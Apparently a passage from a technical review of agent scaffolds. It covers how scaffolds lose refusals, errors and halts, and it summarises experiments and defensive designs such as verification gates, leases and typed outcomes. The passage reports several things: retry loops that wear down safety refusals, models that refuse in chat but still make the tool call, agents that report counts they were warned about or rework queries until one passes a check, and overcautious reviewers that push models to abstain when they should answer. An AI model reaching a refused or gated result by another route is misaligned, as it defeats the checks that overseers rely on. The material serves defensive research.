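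Even complete traces can be hard to interpret. *MAESTRO* (2026), a set of tests for multi-agent systems, found that failed runs often finish without any clear error. Several models given the same results sometimes assigned different causes to a failure. Studies that use a model to label thousands of traces may therefore attribute some failures to the wrong cause.

Benchmark traces also contain little evidence of harm. Bai and colleagues ran their agents in isolated environments and estimated their risk score from patterns in the code. Nobody attacked the programs, and no user lost data. The harm a vulnerability causes may not match its severity, because it also depends on whether anyone deploys the code and how many records are exposed.

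The tasks also differ from deployed work. Bai and colleagues limited each run to ten minutes, and the real vulnerabilities that agents had to fix were each confined to one file. The CVEfixes prompts also named the vulnerability, which a developer's ordinary request often would not do. A benchmark run that starts fresh cannot reproduce a failure like the one in Wu's system, where a note saved after one job silenced the assistant's later replies.

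None of the 14 MAST categories covers a refusal that an agent or a scaffold overrode, or a halt that failed to stop the work. If such cases occurred in the 1,642 traces, they would have been labelled as something else, such as ignoring another agent's input or failing to recognise that a task was complete.

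## Controlled experiments on what agents do with warnings and missing information

A trace can show that an agent had a warning in its prompt, but not what the agent would have done without it. Controlled experiments allow that comparison. They also help to distinguish a signal that never reached the agent, because a tool didn't produce it or the scaffold dropped it, from one that the agent received and ignored. The two can look the same to a user, but better error handling can help with the first and does little for the second.

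### Tool failures with and without an error message

ToolMaze, a benchmark from *When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026), makes tools fail in controlled ways. Nine models used simulated tools to work on 400 tasks, such as looking up a share price and converting it to euros. In an explicit failure, a tool returned an error such as HTTP 404. In a silent failure, it returned a reply in the right format with wrong content, such as a negative number of items in stock. Each failure affected either the first call to the tool or every call.

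An agent counted as recovering if it retried after a one-time fault, switched to another tool, or gave up when no alternative existed. The table shows the average recovery rates.

| How long the fault lasted | Explicit error | Silent error |
|---|---|---|
| First call only | 81.4% | 27.7% |
| Every call | 38.1% | 17.6% |

With an ordinary prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 77% of tasks when nothing failed but only 6% when a tool failed silently on the first call. A prompt that warned about tool failures and explained how to recover raised the 6% to 28%. Larger models were not much better at recovering. Among six open models, a tenfold increase in size was associated with a gain of 17.9 percentage points in ordinary task success and 4.9 points in recovery.

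The 81.4% does not mean that agents would handle a refusal well, because retrying counted as a recovery and ToolMaze did not test denials.

*Knowing When to Stop* (2026) reports that automatic retries by the scaffold made little difference in a test on 102 coding tasks. The scaffold retried up to twice after a fault. When the version-control tool Git failed temporarily, agents solved 53 tasks without the retries and 52 with them. The sample was too small to rule out a moderate benefit or harm.

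### APIs that ignore part of a request

Some silent errors, unlike a negative stock count, look entirely normal. In *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026) studied APIs (interfaces through which programs send each other requests) that ignore part of a request and still return status 200 (success).

Researchers sent searches with slightly wrong filter names to 15 public research APIs. Five rejected the unknown names with an error. The other ten ignored at least one wrong name and returned the count for the unfiltered search. ChEMBL, a database of drug-like molecules, returned 2,921,148 results instead of 4,225. Some APIs also ignored a filter whose value contained a typo, or returned fewer records than requested. In all, 11 of the 15 failed silently in at least one way. The APIs sent no error in these cases, so error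 handlers were not the cause.

Dip and colleagues built a scaffold, SilentGuard, that creates the missing signal by sending extra queries. It relies on a rule that any correct count must satisfy. For two conditions A and B, with N standing for the number of matching records:

```
N(A and B) + N(A and not B) = N(A)
```

Suppose a catalogue contains 120 tumour samples, of which 90 passed a quality check. An agent asks how many tumour samples passed.

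| Query | Working API | API that ignores the quality filter |
|---|---|---|
| Tumour and passed | 90 | 120 |
| Tumour and not passed | 30 | 120 |
| Tumour | 120 | 120 |
| Do the first two add up to the third? | Yes | No, they add up to 240 |

The agent sends only the query in the top row, and 120 is a believable answer. The other two queries expose the fault. SilentGuard repeats the test for each condition, so a search with three conditions needs six extra queries. It then works as follows:

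1. If the counts add up, the scaffold gives the result to the agent unchanged.
2. If they do not, the scaffold sends the agent's query again and repeats the test.
3. If the test fails again, the scaffold removes the count from the result and tells the agent that it could not verify it.
4. If the agent still reports a count that did not pass, the scaffold rejects the answer. After two rejections, it answers that the count cannot be determined.

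### What agents did after a warning

The main experiment had 36 counting tasks on a catalogue of 400 invented records. Dip and colleagues programmed six kinds of fault into the catalogue's server, such as dropping the last filter or adding 1 to the count. The server returned status 200 despite the fault, and the fault recurred on every call. The table shows how often agents gave a wrong count when a fault was present.

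| Model | No guard | Warning | Warning, and the agent may abstain | Scaffold withholds the count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven open models (average) | 74.0% | 70.1% | 18.2% | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.4% | 11.3% | 2.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 62.3% | 53.9% | 35.9% | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 59.0% | 63.2% | 45.1% | 1.4% |

For the open models, a warning that the count had failed a test made almost no difference. The agents had noticed such warnings. In runs with an earlier version of the warning, their average stated confidence was 0.43, compared with 1.00 in runs without a fault, and 40% of the wrong answers mentioned the warning. Even so, agents reported the suspect count in 64.4% of the runs with a warning.

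A separate model acting as a judge had no more success. When it could see the results of the extra queries, it flagged 82.4% of the runs with a fault. In 77.4% of the runs it flagged, the agent reported the flagged count despite the warning.

The task probably contributed to the wrong answers, because it told agents to return a number. Adding a short statement to the prompt that they could answer that the count could not be determined cut the open models' wrong answers from 70.1% to 18.2%. With the same addition but no test results, 73.3% of answers were wrong, so agents needed both a reason to doubt the number and permission to say so. Even with both, the share of wrong answers ranged from 0% for one open model to 59% for another.

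Blocking also depends on the judge having good evidence. When the scaffold enforced the judge's verdict, 70.8% of answers were wrong if the judge lacked access to the extra queries, compared with 6.1% if it had access. When the judge had access but the scaffold passed on the same verdict only as advice, 71.2% were wrong.

Dip and colleagues also tried a version that accepted only verified counts but left the rejected number visible. With this version, open models gave wrong answers in 8.8% of runs, and one model did so in 24.8%. About half of these errors came from agents that kept changing the query until a different one passed the test, then reported that query's count.

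Across the three frontier models, withholding the count cut wrong answers from 70.2% to 0.5%. Sol usually heeded a warning, but Terra often did not, and Luna's error rate rose slightly when it was warned. When Dip and colleagues told these models to run the test themselves, only 4.5% of answers were wrong, but the models also stopped answering ordinary questions. Their accuracy on tasks with no fault fell from 92.1% to 20.4%, compared with 98.1% under SilentGuard.

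### What withholding costs and which faults escape it

SilentGuard prevents wrong answers mainly by withholding answers. When a fault was present, the open models reported that the count could not be determined in 95.8% of runs. Correct answers fell from 16.4% to 2.4%, because SilentGuard often withheld the count even when the fault had not changed it. If a quarter of all tasks involved a faulty API, agents would answer 67% of tasks with SilentGuard and 90% without it. Of those answers, 3.3% would be wrong with SilentGuard and 24.6% without it.

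The test cannot detect some faults. Suppose a catalogue of 400 records has 10 in batch 1, and the API also counts batches 10 to 19 because their names begin with the same digit. It might return 110 records in batch 1 and 290 outside it, which still add up to 400, so the error goes undetected. On six new kinds of fault, which Dip and colleagues wrote after finalizing the method, SilentGuard cut wrong counts only from 61.1% to 24.5%. All the remaining errors came from faults the test could not detect.

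A version that tried to repair the count was riskier. It recovered the right number in 57.3% of runs with the original faults, but on the new faults it marked 49 wrong counts as verified, which is similar to the fail-plausible output in Wu's incidents.

Agents recovered more often when an error message showed them how to fix the request. Dip and colleagues tested agents on nine real APIs, giving them documentation with one wrong filter name. SilentGuard cut wrong answers from 89.8% to 21.3% and raised correct ones from 3.5% to 69.5%. Nearly all of this improvement came from a simpler check that rejected any filter name missing from the API's published list. The rejection included the valid names, so the agent could often correct its query. Agents did worse on APIs where the filter had to go inside a search string, because the list did not show how to write it.

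Sending every call twice left 74.4% of answers wrong in the main experiment because the faults did not go away. On ToolMaze's one-time silent faults, repeating calls completed 60.4% of tasks, compared with 47.6% for SilentGuard, but it also repeated bookings, payments and messages an average of 2.36 times per run.

Dip and colleagues wrote down predictions before each planned experiment and reported that 13 of the 39 predictions failed, which makes selective reporting less likely. The frontier runs are weaker evidence because they had no written predictions, all three models came from OpenAI, and company policy prevents the release of their logs from the main experiment. The tasks were also questions that had a single number as the answer, and an agent that misreports a count may behave differently when a warning is about deleting something.

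### Agents that disregard a tool or another agent

*Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) tested how agents respond when a search tool refuses outright. The agents were given questions that the available passages couldn't answer. An ordinary search tool returned irrelevant passages, and agents often copied an answer from them. When the tool refused instead, three agents, running on Claude Haiku 4.5 and two Qwen models, declined to answer 83.7% of the time, up from 24.4%. Agents running on the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 hardly changed, declining 3.2% of the time, up from 1.4%.

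An instruction in the prompt had the opposite pattern, raising the share of declined questions to 17.3% for Sonnet and Opus and to 32.3% for the other three agents. Whether the same signal works can therefore depend on both the channel and the model, and more capable models do not always follow it more often. The tool refused because it lacked information, so the result may not apply to denied permissions.

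Orchestrators sometimes resend a task even after receiving a correct answer. *Lost in Delegation* (2026) examined orchestrators that sent factual questions to other agents. On average, they immediately repeated between 6.6% and 8.6% of the tasks, and GPT-5 repeated up to 54% on one set of questions. They did this even though they had been told that the other agent specialised in finding facts. The orchestrating model chose to repeat the tasks, and retry code was not responsible. An orchestrator that does this might also resend a task that a subagent has refused.

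### Answer options lost when a scaffold splits a question

Information can also be lost before it reaches any agent. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested six models on four safety benchmarks, which cover social bias, false beliefs, flattery of the user's opinions, and whether models refuse the right requests. Each model answered directly and through three scaffolds, producing 60,112 scored responses in total.

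| Set-up | How it works | Safe responses | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | The model answers in one call | 75.9% | |
| ReAct | The model reasons and can use simple tools for up to five rounds | 75.1% | −0.8 points |
| Critic | A second copy of the model reviews the answer, and the first may revise it once | 75.0% | −0.8 points |
| Map-reduce | The model splits the question, separate workers answer the parts, and a final call combines them | 68.6% | −7.3 points |

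Three of the four benchmarks were multiple-choice, and the map-reduce scaffold usually left the answer options out of the workers' prompts. Gringras recorded 150 map-reduce runs, some on questions without options. Markers such as "(A)" appeared in 75 of the 150 prompts for the splitting step but in 8 of the 423 worker prompts.

Suppose a passage mentions an older and a younger colleague without indicating which one forgot a meeting, and the correct option is "cannot be determined". A worker that receives only the question "Who forgot the meeting?", without the answer options, may name one of them, and the final call then builds on that name. The "cannot be determined" option serves the same purpose as the permission to abstain in Dip and colleagues' experiment, but here the scaffold removed it by accident.

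To test this explanation, Gringras added the options to every worker's prompt, with a note to consider them. Five models answered the same 200 questions about bias and false beliefs in each set-up.

| Model | Safe answers, direct | Map-reduce | Map-reduce with the options restored | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 189 | 157 | 186 | 91% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 162 | 101 | 141 | 66% |
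| Mistral Large 2 | 169 | 134 | 156 | 63% |
| GPT-5.2 | 176 | 146 | 158 | 40% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 158 | 143 | 143 | 0% |

The missing options probably explain a large part of the loss for four of the five models, but the added note may also have contributed to the recovery.

### Why the lower score is partly a measurement effect

Removing the answer options changes the test as well as the information available to the workers. Gringras gave five models 220 questions in both multiple-choice and open-ended form. On the flattery questions, the models resisted the user's opinion in 33.7% of multiple-choice answers and 53.3% of open-ended ones. On general knowledge questions, they scored higher in multiple-choice form (85.4%) than in open-ended form (76.2%). The two formats needed different scoring methods, which may account for some of the difference.

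A map-reduce worker that doesn't see the answer options is in effect answering an open-ended question, and the final call has to turn its answer into a letter. Part of the 7.3-point drop therefore arises because the test no longer works as intended, and that part does not show that the models became more willing to do harm. A further comparison supports this. When Gringras gave three workers the whole question and combined their answers, the multiple-choice total was 772 out of 1,100, the same as for a direct call, so using several calls did not by itself lower the score.

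The dropped text is still a loss of information. A scaffold that splits up a request to clean a database could likewise leave "do not touch the frozen invoices" out of a worker's prompt, though Gringras did not test such instructions.

The results count against a general claim that scaffolds make models less safe. Two of the three scaffolds changed the average by less than 2 points, the threshold Gringras had set in advance for a change that matters. The choice of scaffold explained 0.5% of the variation in outcomes, while the choice of benchmark explained 15.1%. Map-reduce also affected models in opposite directions, lowering Opus 4.6's score on the flattery questions by 16.8 points and raising Llama 4's by 18.8.

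But a small average change can hide a large one on one type of question. On questions about bias, the critic raised accuracy from 96.8% to 98.6% when the question was ambiguous, but lowered it from 84.9% to 67.9% when the passage contained the answer. A reviewer that looks for unsafe answers can apparently push a model towards "cannot be determined" when it should answer.

Opus 4.6 helped build the software for the experiment and was also one of the models tested. Excluding its results reduces the map-reduce loss from 7.3 points to 5.6. The study used simple scaffolds and single-question tasks, so it can't show what happens when a warning arrives halfway through a long job.

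### Problems that agents in teams leave to others

A warning can also get lost when work is divided among agents, because none of them takes responsibility for the whole. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared one agent with a team of nine on the same tasks. The main task was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. According to the instructions, treatment costs $4,000, a discharge costs $500 and a missed case is fatal. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient.

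No program could meet both the safety goal and the cost goal, so the agents had to choose between them. The test had 100 patients, 28 of them with sepsis, and even a program that treated 27 of those 28 and nobody else would cost an average of $1,445. The safety score was the share of sepsis cases that an agent's program caught.

The team had a manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. The manager divided the program into eight parts and gave one to each programmer. The programmers shared a folder but could not send each other messages. Srinivasan and colleagues ran each set-up about 30 times with each of five Claude models.

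Teams running on Claude Mythos Preview caught 59 percentage points fewer cases than the same model working alone. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7, 35 for Opus 4.6, 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. A model's gap on this task was a poor guide to its gap on a second task, which involved a program that recommends news articles without spreading misinformation. There, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17.

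To find out why, the researchers had another model read the transcripts and label what the agents did, supporting each label with a quotation. The model recorded whether any agent had tested the finished program on real data, noticed that it was missing patients, and tried to fix it. It also recorded whether an agent had said that someone else should fix the problem or argued that it did not need fixing. If an agent noticed the problem but did not respond in any of these ways, the researchers counted the problem as ignored.

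Both losses appeared. Across the five models, at least one agent noticed the harm in only about 27% of ordinary team runs on the sepsis task. In most of the other runs, no agent had seen the complete program fail, so there was no warning to ignore. Agents in Mythos Preview teams that did notice the harm were less likely to try to fix it than an agent working alone. The agents kept to their assigned parts, which is often good behaviour, but here it left no one to deal with a fault in the whole program.

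Averaged over the models, a single agent scored 24.1 points higher than a team. The gap fell to 18.4 points when the researchers adjusted for whether anyone had tested the program, to 16.8 when they also adjusted for whether anyone had noticed harm, and to 3.9 when they added whether anyone had tried a fix. Together the three behaviours account for 84% of the gap. The size of each drop is less informative, because an agent can fix only what it has noticed. The researchers assigned the set-ups at random but only observed the behaviours, so the 84% does not prove that the behaviours caused the gap.

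### Which remedies helped the teams

Srinivasan and colleagues tried several ways of organising the team. The table shows the average gain in safety score over the ordinary team.

| Change | Sepsis task | News task |
|---|---|---|
| A group chat for all nine agents | +12.5 points | +4.3 points |
| A written statement of the safety requirements, which the manager prepared first | +15.2 points | +5.3 points |
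| One programmer with responsibility for safety and power to change any file | +26.4 points | +1.5 points |
| The written statement and the responsible programmer together | +31.8 points | +8.5 points |
| One agent working alone, for comparison | +24.1 points | +12.4 points |

Combining the responsible programmer with the written statement was the most reliable remedy. The programmer made testing and fixing more common on the sepsis task, while the statement seems to have made all the agents more cautious without changing how often they tested. With both, teams running on Opus 4.6 were still about 8 points behind a single agent on the news task.

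Reviews did not reliably help, even when reviewers were told to consider the safety of the whole system. Telling every programmer that they were personally responsible did not reliably help either, nor did requiring them to report concerns to the manager. The failed reviews resemble those in the traces Bai and colleagues studied, where reviewer agents approved insecure code. A reviewer of one part may never see a fault that appears when the parts run together.

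The explanation fits the news task less well. Testing, noticing and fixing accounted for only 16% of the gap there, and that share could be due to chance. All the models came from Anthropic, whose researchers took part in the study. The safety score also ignores cost, so a program that treated every patient would score 100%. Some of the gains may come from the teams choosing more caution rather than writing better programs.

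### Refusals followed by a retry

None of the experiments by Zhu, Dip, Gringras and Srinivasan and their colleagues tested what an agent did after a model's refusal passed through retry code. *CT0* (2026) reports a narrower measurement, in which a retry loop placed after a cybersecurity model's refusals cut the refusal rate on the hardest requests from 78% to 60%.

*ArcticSwarm* (2026) describes a multi-agent research system whose scaffold sends the orchestrator's final answer back for another attempt if it is a refusal. This could be useful if the model was merely unsure of its answer, but it would also push a model to answer after it had refused for safety reasons.

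The test software in *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) stops a run at the first refusal it detects. It counts a refusal when the provider returns a content-filter notice, or when a reply makes no tool call and contains a phrase that apologizes, claims inability or cites policy. On one of its two benchmarks, a run can contain a refusal and still earn points if a later or retried attempt gives the right answer, so a reader who saw only the points would not know that the model had refused.

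Text refusals are also an incomplete measure of what agents do. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) gave models 2,304 prompts and found that they often refused an unsafe request in chat but made the corresponding tool call when they had tools. In some cases they did this for 66% of the requests they had refused in chat. An experiment on retries would therefore need to record the tool calls after each attempt as well as the reply.

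## Designs that keep the signal, and tests of them

Ordinary code caused most of the losses described so far, so better code can prevent many of them. Six designs each address a different kind of loss. Some of the designs are decades old, and most tests of them on agents have used simulated tools.

### Separate types for separate outcomes

Many scaffolds record a tool call as either a success or a failure and then retry the failures. With typed outcomes, each kind of result has its own value, and the scaffold has a rule for each:

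| Outcome | Meaning | What the scaffold may do |
|---|---|---|
| Done | The action took effect | Start the next step |
| Temporary fault | The service was busy and did nothing | Retry, up to a limit |
| Denied | A person, rule or check refused the action | Stop and report the reason |
| Cancelled | A person or program halted the work | Stop and find out what already happened |
| Unknown | No reply came, and the action may have taken effect | Look up the action before doing anything else |

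The scaffold retries an action only if the error is on a list of known temporary faults, and it treats any other error as final. Hive's worker would not have rerun cancelled tasks under this rule. However, somebody has to classify every error, and a temporary fault missing from the list will stop work unnecessarily.

Rivera's *Keep a refusal from becoming a success* shows how to build such types for an agent that orders replacement cards. The code computes the reply's `ok` field from the outcome, so a programmer can't set it by hand. The prompt tells the model to promise a card only if it has received an order reference, which a refusal can't include. Rivera separates refusals the caller can resolve, by proving their identity, from those the caller can't, such as one caused by a waiting period after a change of address. Offering to "try again in a moment" makes sense only for the first kind.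 The paper is a tutorial with sample code, not an experiment.

*Sema Code* (2026) describes a coding-agent system that distinguishes a user's refusal from an ordinary abort and keeps the refusal in the conversation permanently. If an interruption comes before a planned tool call starts, the system records a placeholder result for that call. This avoids the error that Gupta reported in LangGraph, where a cancelled call left no result.

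The "unknown" type has the best experimental support. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) tested an agent on two simulated office tasks, activating a customer's account and recording an invoice. One version of the agent retried after any error, while the other checked whether the action had taken effect before retrying. At the highest fault rate, checking first reduced the share of runs with a duplicate action from 72% to 20% on the first task and from 76% to 20% on the second.

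In a separate test, agents that checked but never retried completed 80% of tasks, about as many as agents that checked and then retried (72%). Agents that retried without checking completed 58%. The comparison somewhat favours the new design, because the prompt told this last group to retry without checking. Each setting had only 25 runs. Developers have to write a separate check for every kind of action, and a check that runs too early can miss a change that isn't visible yet.

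### Errors that keep their cause

When a layer of code translates an error, it can attach the original instead of replacing it. Python does this within one process with `raise ToolError("delete failed") from e`. Exceptions can't cross to another process or machine, so there the cause needs its own fields:

```
{ "outcome": "denied",
  "source": "invoice database",
  "cause": "records under legal hold",
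  "passed_through": ["tool server", "network client"] }
```

Putting the outcome in a fixed field prevents dilution, as when a quota error reached the owner of a personal assistant as "502". After that incident, Wu required every layer to preserve the original cause. A fixed field also helps retry code, which otherwise has to search inside wrapped exceptions, as Hadoop's does.

Passing on an error's original text can expose a password, or reveal the existence of a file that the server is configured to hide by returning a 404. In an agent, the error often goes next to a model, which may treat the text as ordinary content, as happened with the false crisis report. The scaffold should therefore base its decisions on the fixed fields, remove secrets, and label the text as an error before adding it to a prompt. The evidence for this design comes mainly from incidents and bug reports, which show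 the harm done when an error's cause is missing but not how much an agent improves when it receives the cause.

### Halts that reach every task

Structured concurrency is a rule that a task can't finish until every task it started has finished, and that cancelling the parent also cancels its children. Python has supported it since version 3.11. In outline:

```
with task_group as group:
    group.start(delete_old_records)
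    group.start(write_summary)
# the program reaches this line only after both tasks have ended
```

A program built this way can't report that it has stopped while a child task is still deleting records in the background. However, the rule covers only tasks inside one program, and cancelling a task usually works only if its code responds to the request.

*Nexus* (2026) compared tasks that cooperate with cancellation, by checking for it before each stage, with tasks that don't. Each task had twelve stages that each added a line to a record, and the researchers cancelled it after the third. The tasks that checked stopped there. The others completed all twelve stages, adding eight or nine lines after the system had responded to the cancellation. The database listed both kinds as "cancelled".

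Popular frameworks have the same weakness. *Airlock* (2026) compares their stop commands and finds that they mostly rely on the running code to cooperate, and that killing the process is the only way to force a stop. OpenAI's Agents SDK, for example, cancels an asynchronous tool the next time the tool pauses to wait for something, but does not stop a synchronous one.

In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested six frameworks with small programs that used no model. Each simulated tool wrote to a log when its action took effect. In all six frameworks, an action could take effect after the framework had reported the run as cancelled. In Python, this happened with tools running on a separate thread. The same tools written as asynchronous code stopped cleanly in the three frameworks where Khan tried them, so whether a halt works can depend on a coding choice the user never sees.

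The tasks themselves should therefore confirm a halt and list the actions that had already taken effect. The agent software in *Agentao* (2026) moves toward this by passing cancellations on to tools that support them and recording an end event for each call that starts. Waiting for confirmation lets one stuck task hold up the whole program. Forcibly killing tasks that miss a deadline solves this but may leave work half done.

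A halt can't reach a program that has lost its connection. A time-limited permission, or lease, covers this case. Suppose an agent's permission to delete records lasts 60 seconds and the orchestrator renews it every 20 seconds. If the connection breaks, the agent can start new deletions for at most another minute. The database has to check the expiry time, because a malfunctioning agent might not. The drawback is that an ordinary network fault also stops agents that are working properly.

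Distributed systems have used leases since the late 1980s, but evidence from agents is indirect. Zhang, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Serving a Revisable World*, built a model server that separates permission from execution in a similar way. When a user changes an instruction, the server first withdraws the old run's permission to publish output, which blocks obsolete output, and then winds down the run's remaining work. The server withdraws permission on command, though, so this doesn't test permissions that lapse on their own.

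### Checks that fail closed or open

A check can have a separate rule for what happens when the check itself breaks:

```
if check_is_broken:
    if action in [read_public_page, format_code]: allow()
    else: block()
```

Claude Code's `onFailure` setting lets developers choose, for each hook, whether to block an action when the check fails to run. Blocking by default prevents a crashed or missing check from going unnoticed. Exceptions to blocking need care, because reading a file is harmless only if the agent can't then send its contents to someone else. A rule for each tool is too coarse, since a shell tool can both list files and delete them.

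Khan's remedy for the faulty stop commands is a program called SoundGate. Tools must get its approval before they act, and a developer adds this step by wrapping each tool. If the developer forgets to wrap one, that tool acts unchecked and nobody is told. Khan then blocked the tools' network access to everything except SoundGate. With this block, the same mistake caused a "network unreachable" error the first time the tool ran, so the developer would notice it during testing.

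### Enforcement by the scaffold

A scaffold can give a model a rule to follow or enforce the rule directly. In the experiment by Dip and colleagues, withholding a suspect number prevented far more wrong answers than warning the agent about it. That experiment tested answers to questions, but a similar approach has worked for actions.

Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, used a benchmark in which an agent handles requests from airline customers. The agent has a written policy, but its tools carry out any properly formed request, even one the policy forbids. In 78% of the failures, the database ended up wrong although no tool had reported an error. The researchers added four gates, which are short functions that run before a change to the database. In outline, one of them is:

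```
function check_cancellation(call, database):
    booking = database.read(call.booking_id)
    if not eligible(booking): return Reject("not eligible")
    return Allow
```

GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model from 2024, completed 42.0% of tasks with the gates and 29.6% without them. A repeat with three times as many runs found almost the same gain. The share of tasks that the agent completed in all five attempts rose from 8% to 26%. In one task, the customer lies to get a cancellation that the policy forbids. Agents with the gate handled it correctly in 16 of 16 runs, compared with at most one of 16 for agents without it, because the gate checks the booking rather than the customer's story.

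The newer GPT-5.2 also improved, from 61.2% to 71.6%, though Reddy and colleagues did not repeat that test. They also did not check whether a more forceful prompt would have worked as well. Part of the gain may come from the reason attached to each rejection, which helps the agent choose another plan.

A gate guarantees only that it will block the action it covers. In one task, the agent kept running into the same rejection and never found an acceptable alternative. An agent can also look for another route to the forbidden result. *Agentao* instructs the model with each denial not to try other means, and Rivera recommends naming the forbidden workarounds in the prompt. The model can ignore these instructions, so the scaffold also has to check the other routes, including the shell. A gate also cannot apply a rule that needs human judgement.

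### Alarms that do not depend on what they watch

An alarm about a broken component should not have to pass through that component. After the nine-hour gateway outage, Wu sent gateway alerts by a second channel that the gateway could not take down. Wu also changed the monitoring script that had stopped for seven days unnoticed. The script now updates a file each time it runs, and a separate job checks the file's age:

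```
monitor:  check_everything(); save_time(file)
watcher:  if age(file) > limit: alert(second_channel)
```

The watcher treats silence as a problem, whereas an alarm that sends a message only after an error is silent both when all is well and when the alarm itself has stopped working. The file, like ZooKeeper's heartbeats, shows only that a program is running, so a good alarm should also test whether the system does what users need.

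Wu therefore has a model review the previous day's output. The model has found real faults, including a fabrication, but it has also reported a complete message as cut off. Wu still spends half an hour a week reading the output as a user would, and finds more faults that way than the automatic checks do. Each extra channel needs maintenance, and two channels can share a weakness, such as the quiet-hours filter in the gateway outage.

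### Why the final actor must check permission again

In 1984, Jerome Saltzer, David Reed and David Clark published the end-to-end argument, a principle for deciding where in a system a function belongs. Their main example is copying a file from one computer to another. The network can check the data on every link, but a fault in a computer's memory or disk can still damage the file. Only comparing the finished copy with the original covers every step.

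"End-to-End Arguments in System Design" describes a network that checked data on each link between its gateways. One gateway occasionally swapped two bytes while moving data within its own memory, where no check applied. This corrupted some of an operating system's source files, and their owners had to compare them by hand with old printouts. Checks along the way are still useful because they catch many errors early, but they can't replace a check at the final destination.

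The same reasoning applies to permissions. Suppose a manager approves the deletion of some invoices at 10:00 and the request waits in a queue. At 10:05, the lawyers freeze the invoices. At 10:10, the request reaches the database. Every layer has passed on the approval correctly, but the deletion is now forbidden, and only a check at the moment of deletion can prevent it. The check and the deletion should also be a single operation, so that a freeze can't begin between them:

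```
delete from invoices where age > 7 years and legal_hold = false
```

Reddy and colleagues' results on a second set of tasks fit this argument. Adding gates did not help in a simulated shop, where the tools already reject forbidden requests. The success rate fell from 62.5% to 57.8%, a difference that could be due to chance, though a faulty gate explains much of it. The airline's tools had no such checks, so the check had to happen earlier.

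Many services can't know about a user's restrictions. An email server has no record that its owner said to wait for approval. In such cases, a gate placed directly in front of the service can make the final check. SoundGate handles each action roughly as follows:

```
if the run is cancelled:                  refuse
if this action already went ahead:        refuse as a duplicate
if a person rejected this action:         refuse
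if it needs approval:                     hold until a person decides
otherwise:                                release
```

Khan found that five of the six frameworks can pause an agent to ask for approval, but the pause applies only to the branch that asked. Any other action in the same step goes ahead while the person is still deciding, and a rejection comes too late to stop it. In 1,000 randomly generated LangGraph workflows, all 577 actions in the same step as the approval request took effect during the pause, while none of the 694 scheduled for later did.

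When real models planned the steps, an action took effect during the pause in 215 of 1,200 runs. SoundGate blocked every such case in Khan's tests and added about a millisecond per action. Khan designed both SoundGate and the tests, and the tasks were artificial, so the results don't show how often this happens in deployed agents. SoundGate's guarantee covers only actions that pass through it.

### One wrapper, before and after

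A hypothetical wrapper for tool calls shows how several of these designs fit together. The old version treats every error alike:

```
function run_tool(call):
    repeat up to 3 times:
        try: return execute(call)
        except AnyError as e: log(e)
    return "Error: the tool failed"
```

The new version has a branch for each outcome:

```
function run_tool(call):
    key = label_for(call)                       # the same on every attempt
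    repeat up to 3 times:
        try:
            return Done(execute(call, key))     # the service rechecks permission
        except Busy as e:
            fault = e
            wait()                              # the only branch that retries
        except Denied as e:
            return Refused(cause=e)
        except Timeout as e:
            if look_up(key) == "done": return Done(key)
            return Unknown(cause=e)
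        except Cancelled:
            stop_children_and_wait()
            record(look_up(key))                # what had already happened?
            raise                               # pass the halt upwards
        except OtherError as e:
            return Failed(cause=e)
    return Failed(cause=fault)
```

The two versions treat the same three events very differently:

| Event | Old wrapper | New wrapper |
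|---|---|---|
| The database refuses a deletion because of a legal hold | Sends the request three times, then tells the model that the tool failed | Sends the request once and returns the refusal with its reason |
| The user presses stop during a deletion | Catches the cancellation, logs it and starts the deletion again | Stops the child tasks, records what the tool had deleted and passes the halt upwards |
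| A payment goes through but the reply times out | Sends the payment again, up to two more times | Finds the payment under its key and reports it as done |

If the lookup finds no payment, the new wrapper returns "unknown" instead of trying again, because the first request may still be on its way. This follows the policy that passed all 42 of Marla and Bhatnagar's refund cases. The user may have to resolve some "unknown" results by hand.

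The code that calls the wrapper must also change. The orchestrator in the invoice example logged a failed result and started the next step anyway, and it would do the same with a `Refused` result. It should continue only after `Done`. The wrapper also depends on the layer below it, because a legal hold reported as a 503 would still look like a busy service.

### Finding bad handlers with Aspirator

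Yuan and colleagues turned the simplest mistakes in their bug study into a checking tool called Aspirator. It reads compiled Java code without running it and warns about three kinds of error handler:

- handlers that are empty or only write to a log
- handlers that catch a broad family of errors and shut the program down
- handlers with "TODO" or "FIXME" in their comments

Fixing what Aspirator found could have prevented 33% of the catastrophic failures in the study's four Java systems. The researchers then ran it on nine systems, which took less than 15 seconds each. Aspirator found 121 bugs and 379 bad practices whose effects were unclear, and raised 115 false alarms (19% of all warnings). The researchers reported 171 cases to developers, one of whom replied, "I fail to see the reason to handle every exception." Developers fixed or confirmed 143 of the cases and rejected 17.

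Aspirator would probably not flag the old wrapper above, although the wrapper's handler only logs the error. Aspirator skips a handler if the `try` block ends with `return` and more code follows, because that code may deal with the error. It also ignores errors in functions that shut down or clean up a program, an exemption that reduced false alarms. Scaffold developers should not copy that exemption, because those functions often carry out a halt.

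### Finding retry bugs with WASABI

The WASABI tool from Stoica and colleagues looks for retry bugs in two ways. The first reuses a project's existing tests:

1. A program-analysis tool and OpenAI's GPT-4 search the source code for places that retry.
2. WASABI runs the project's tests to find out which of them reach those places.
3. It runs the tests again and makes the operation fail, once in some runs and up to 100 times in others.
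4. It reports a bug if the program keeps retrying without a limit, retries without a delay, or fails with a different error from the one WASABI caused.

The second method examines the source code without running it. GPT-4 looks for retries with no limit or no delay, and the program-analysis tool looks for errors that a project retries in most places but not all, or in only a few.

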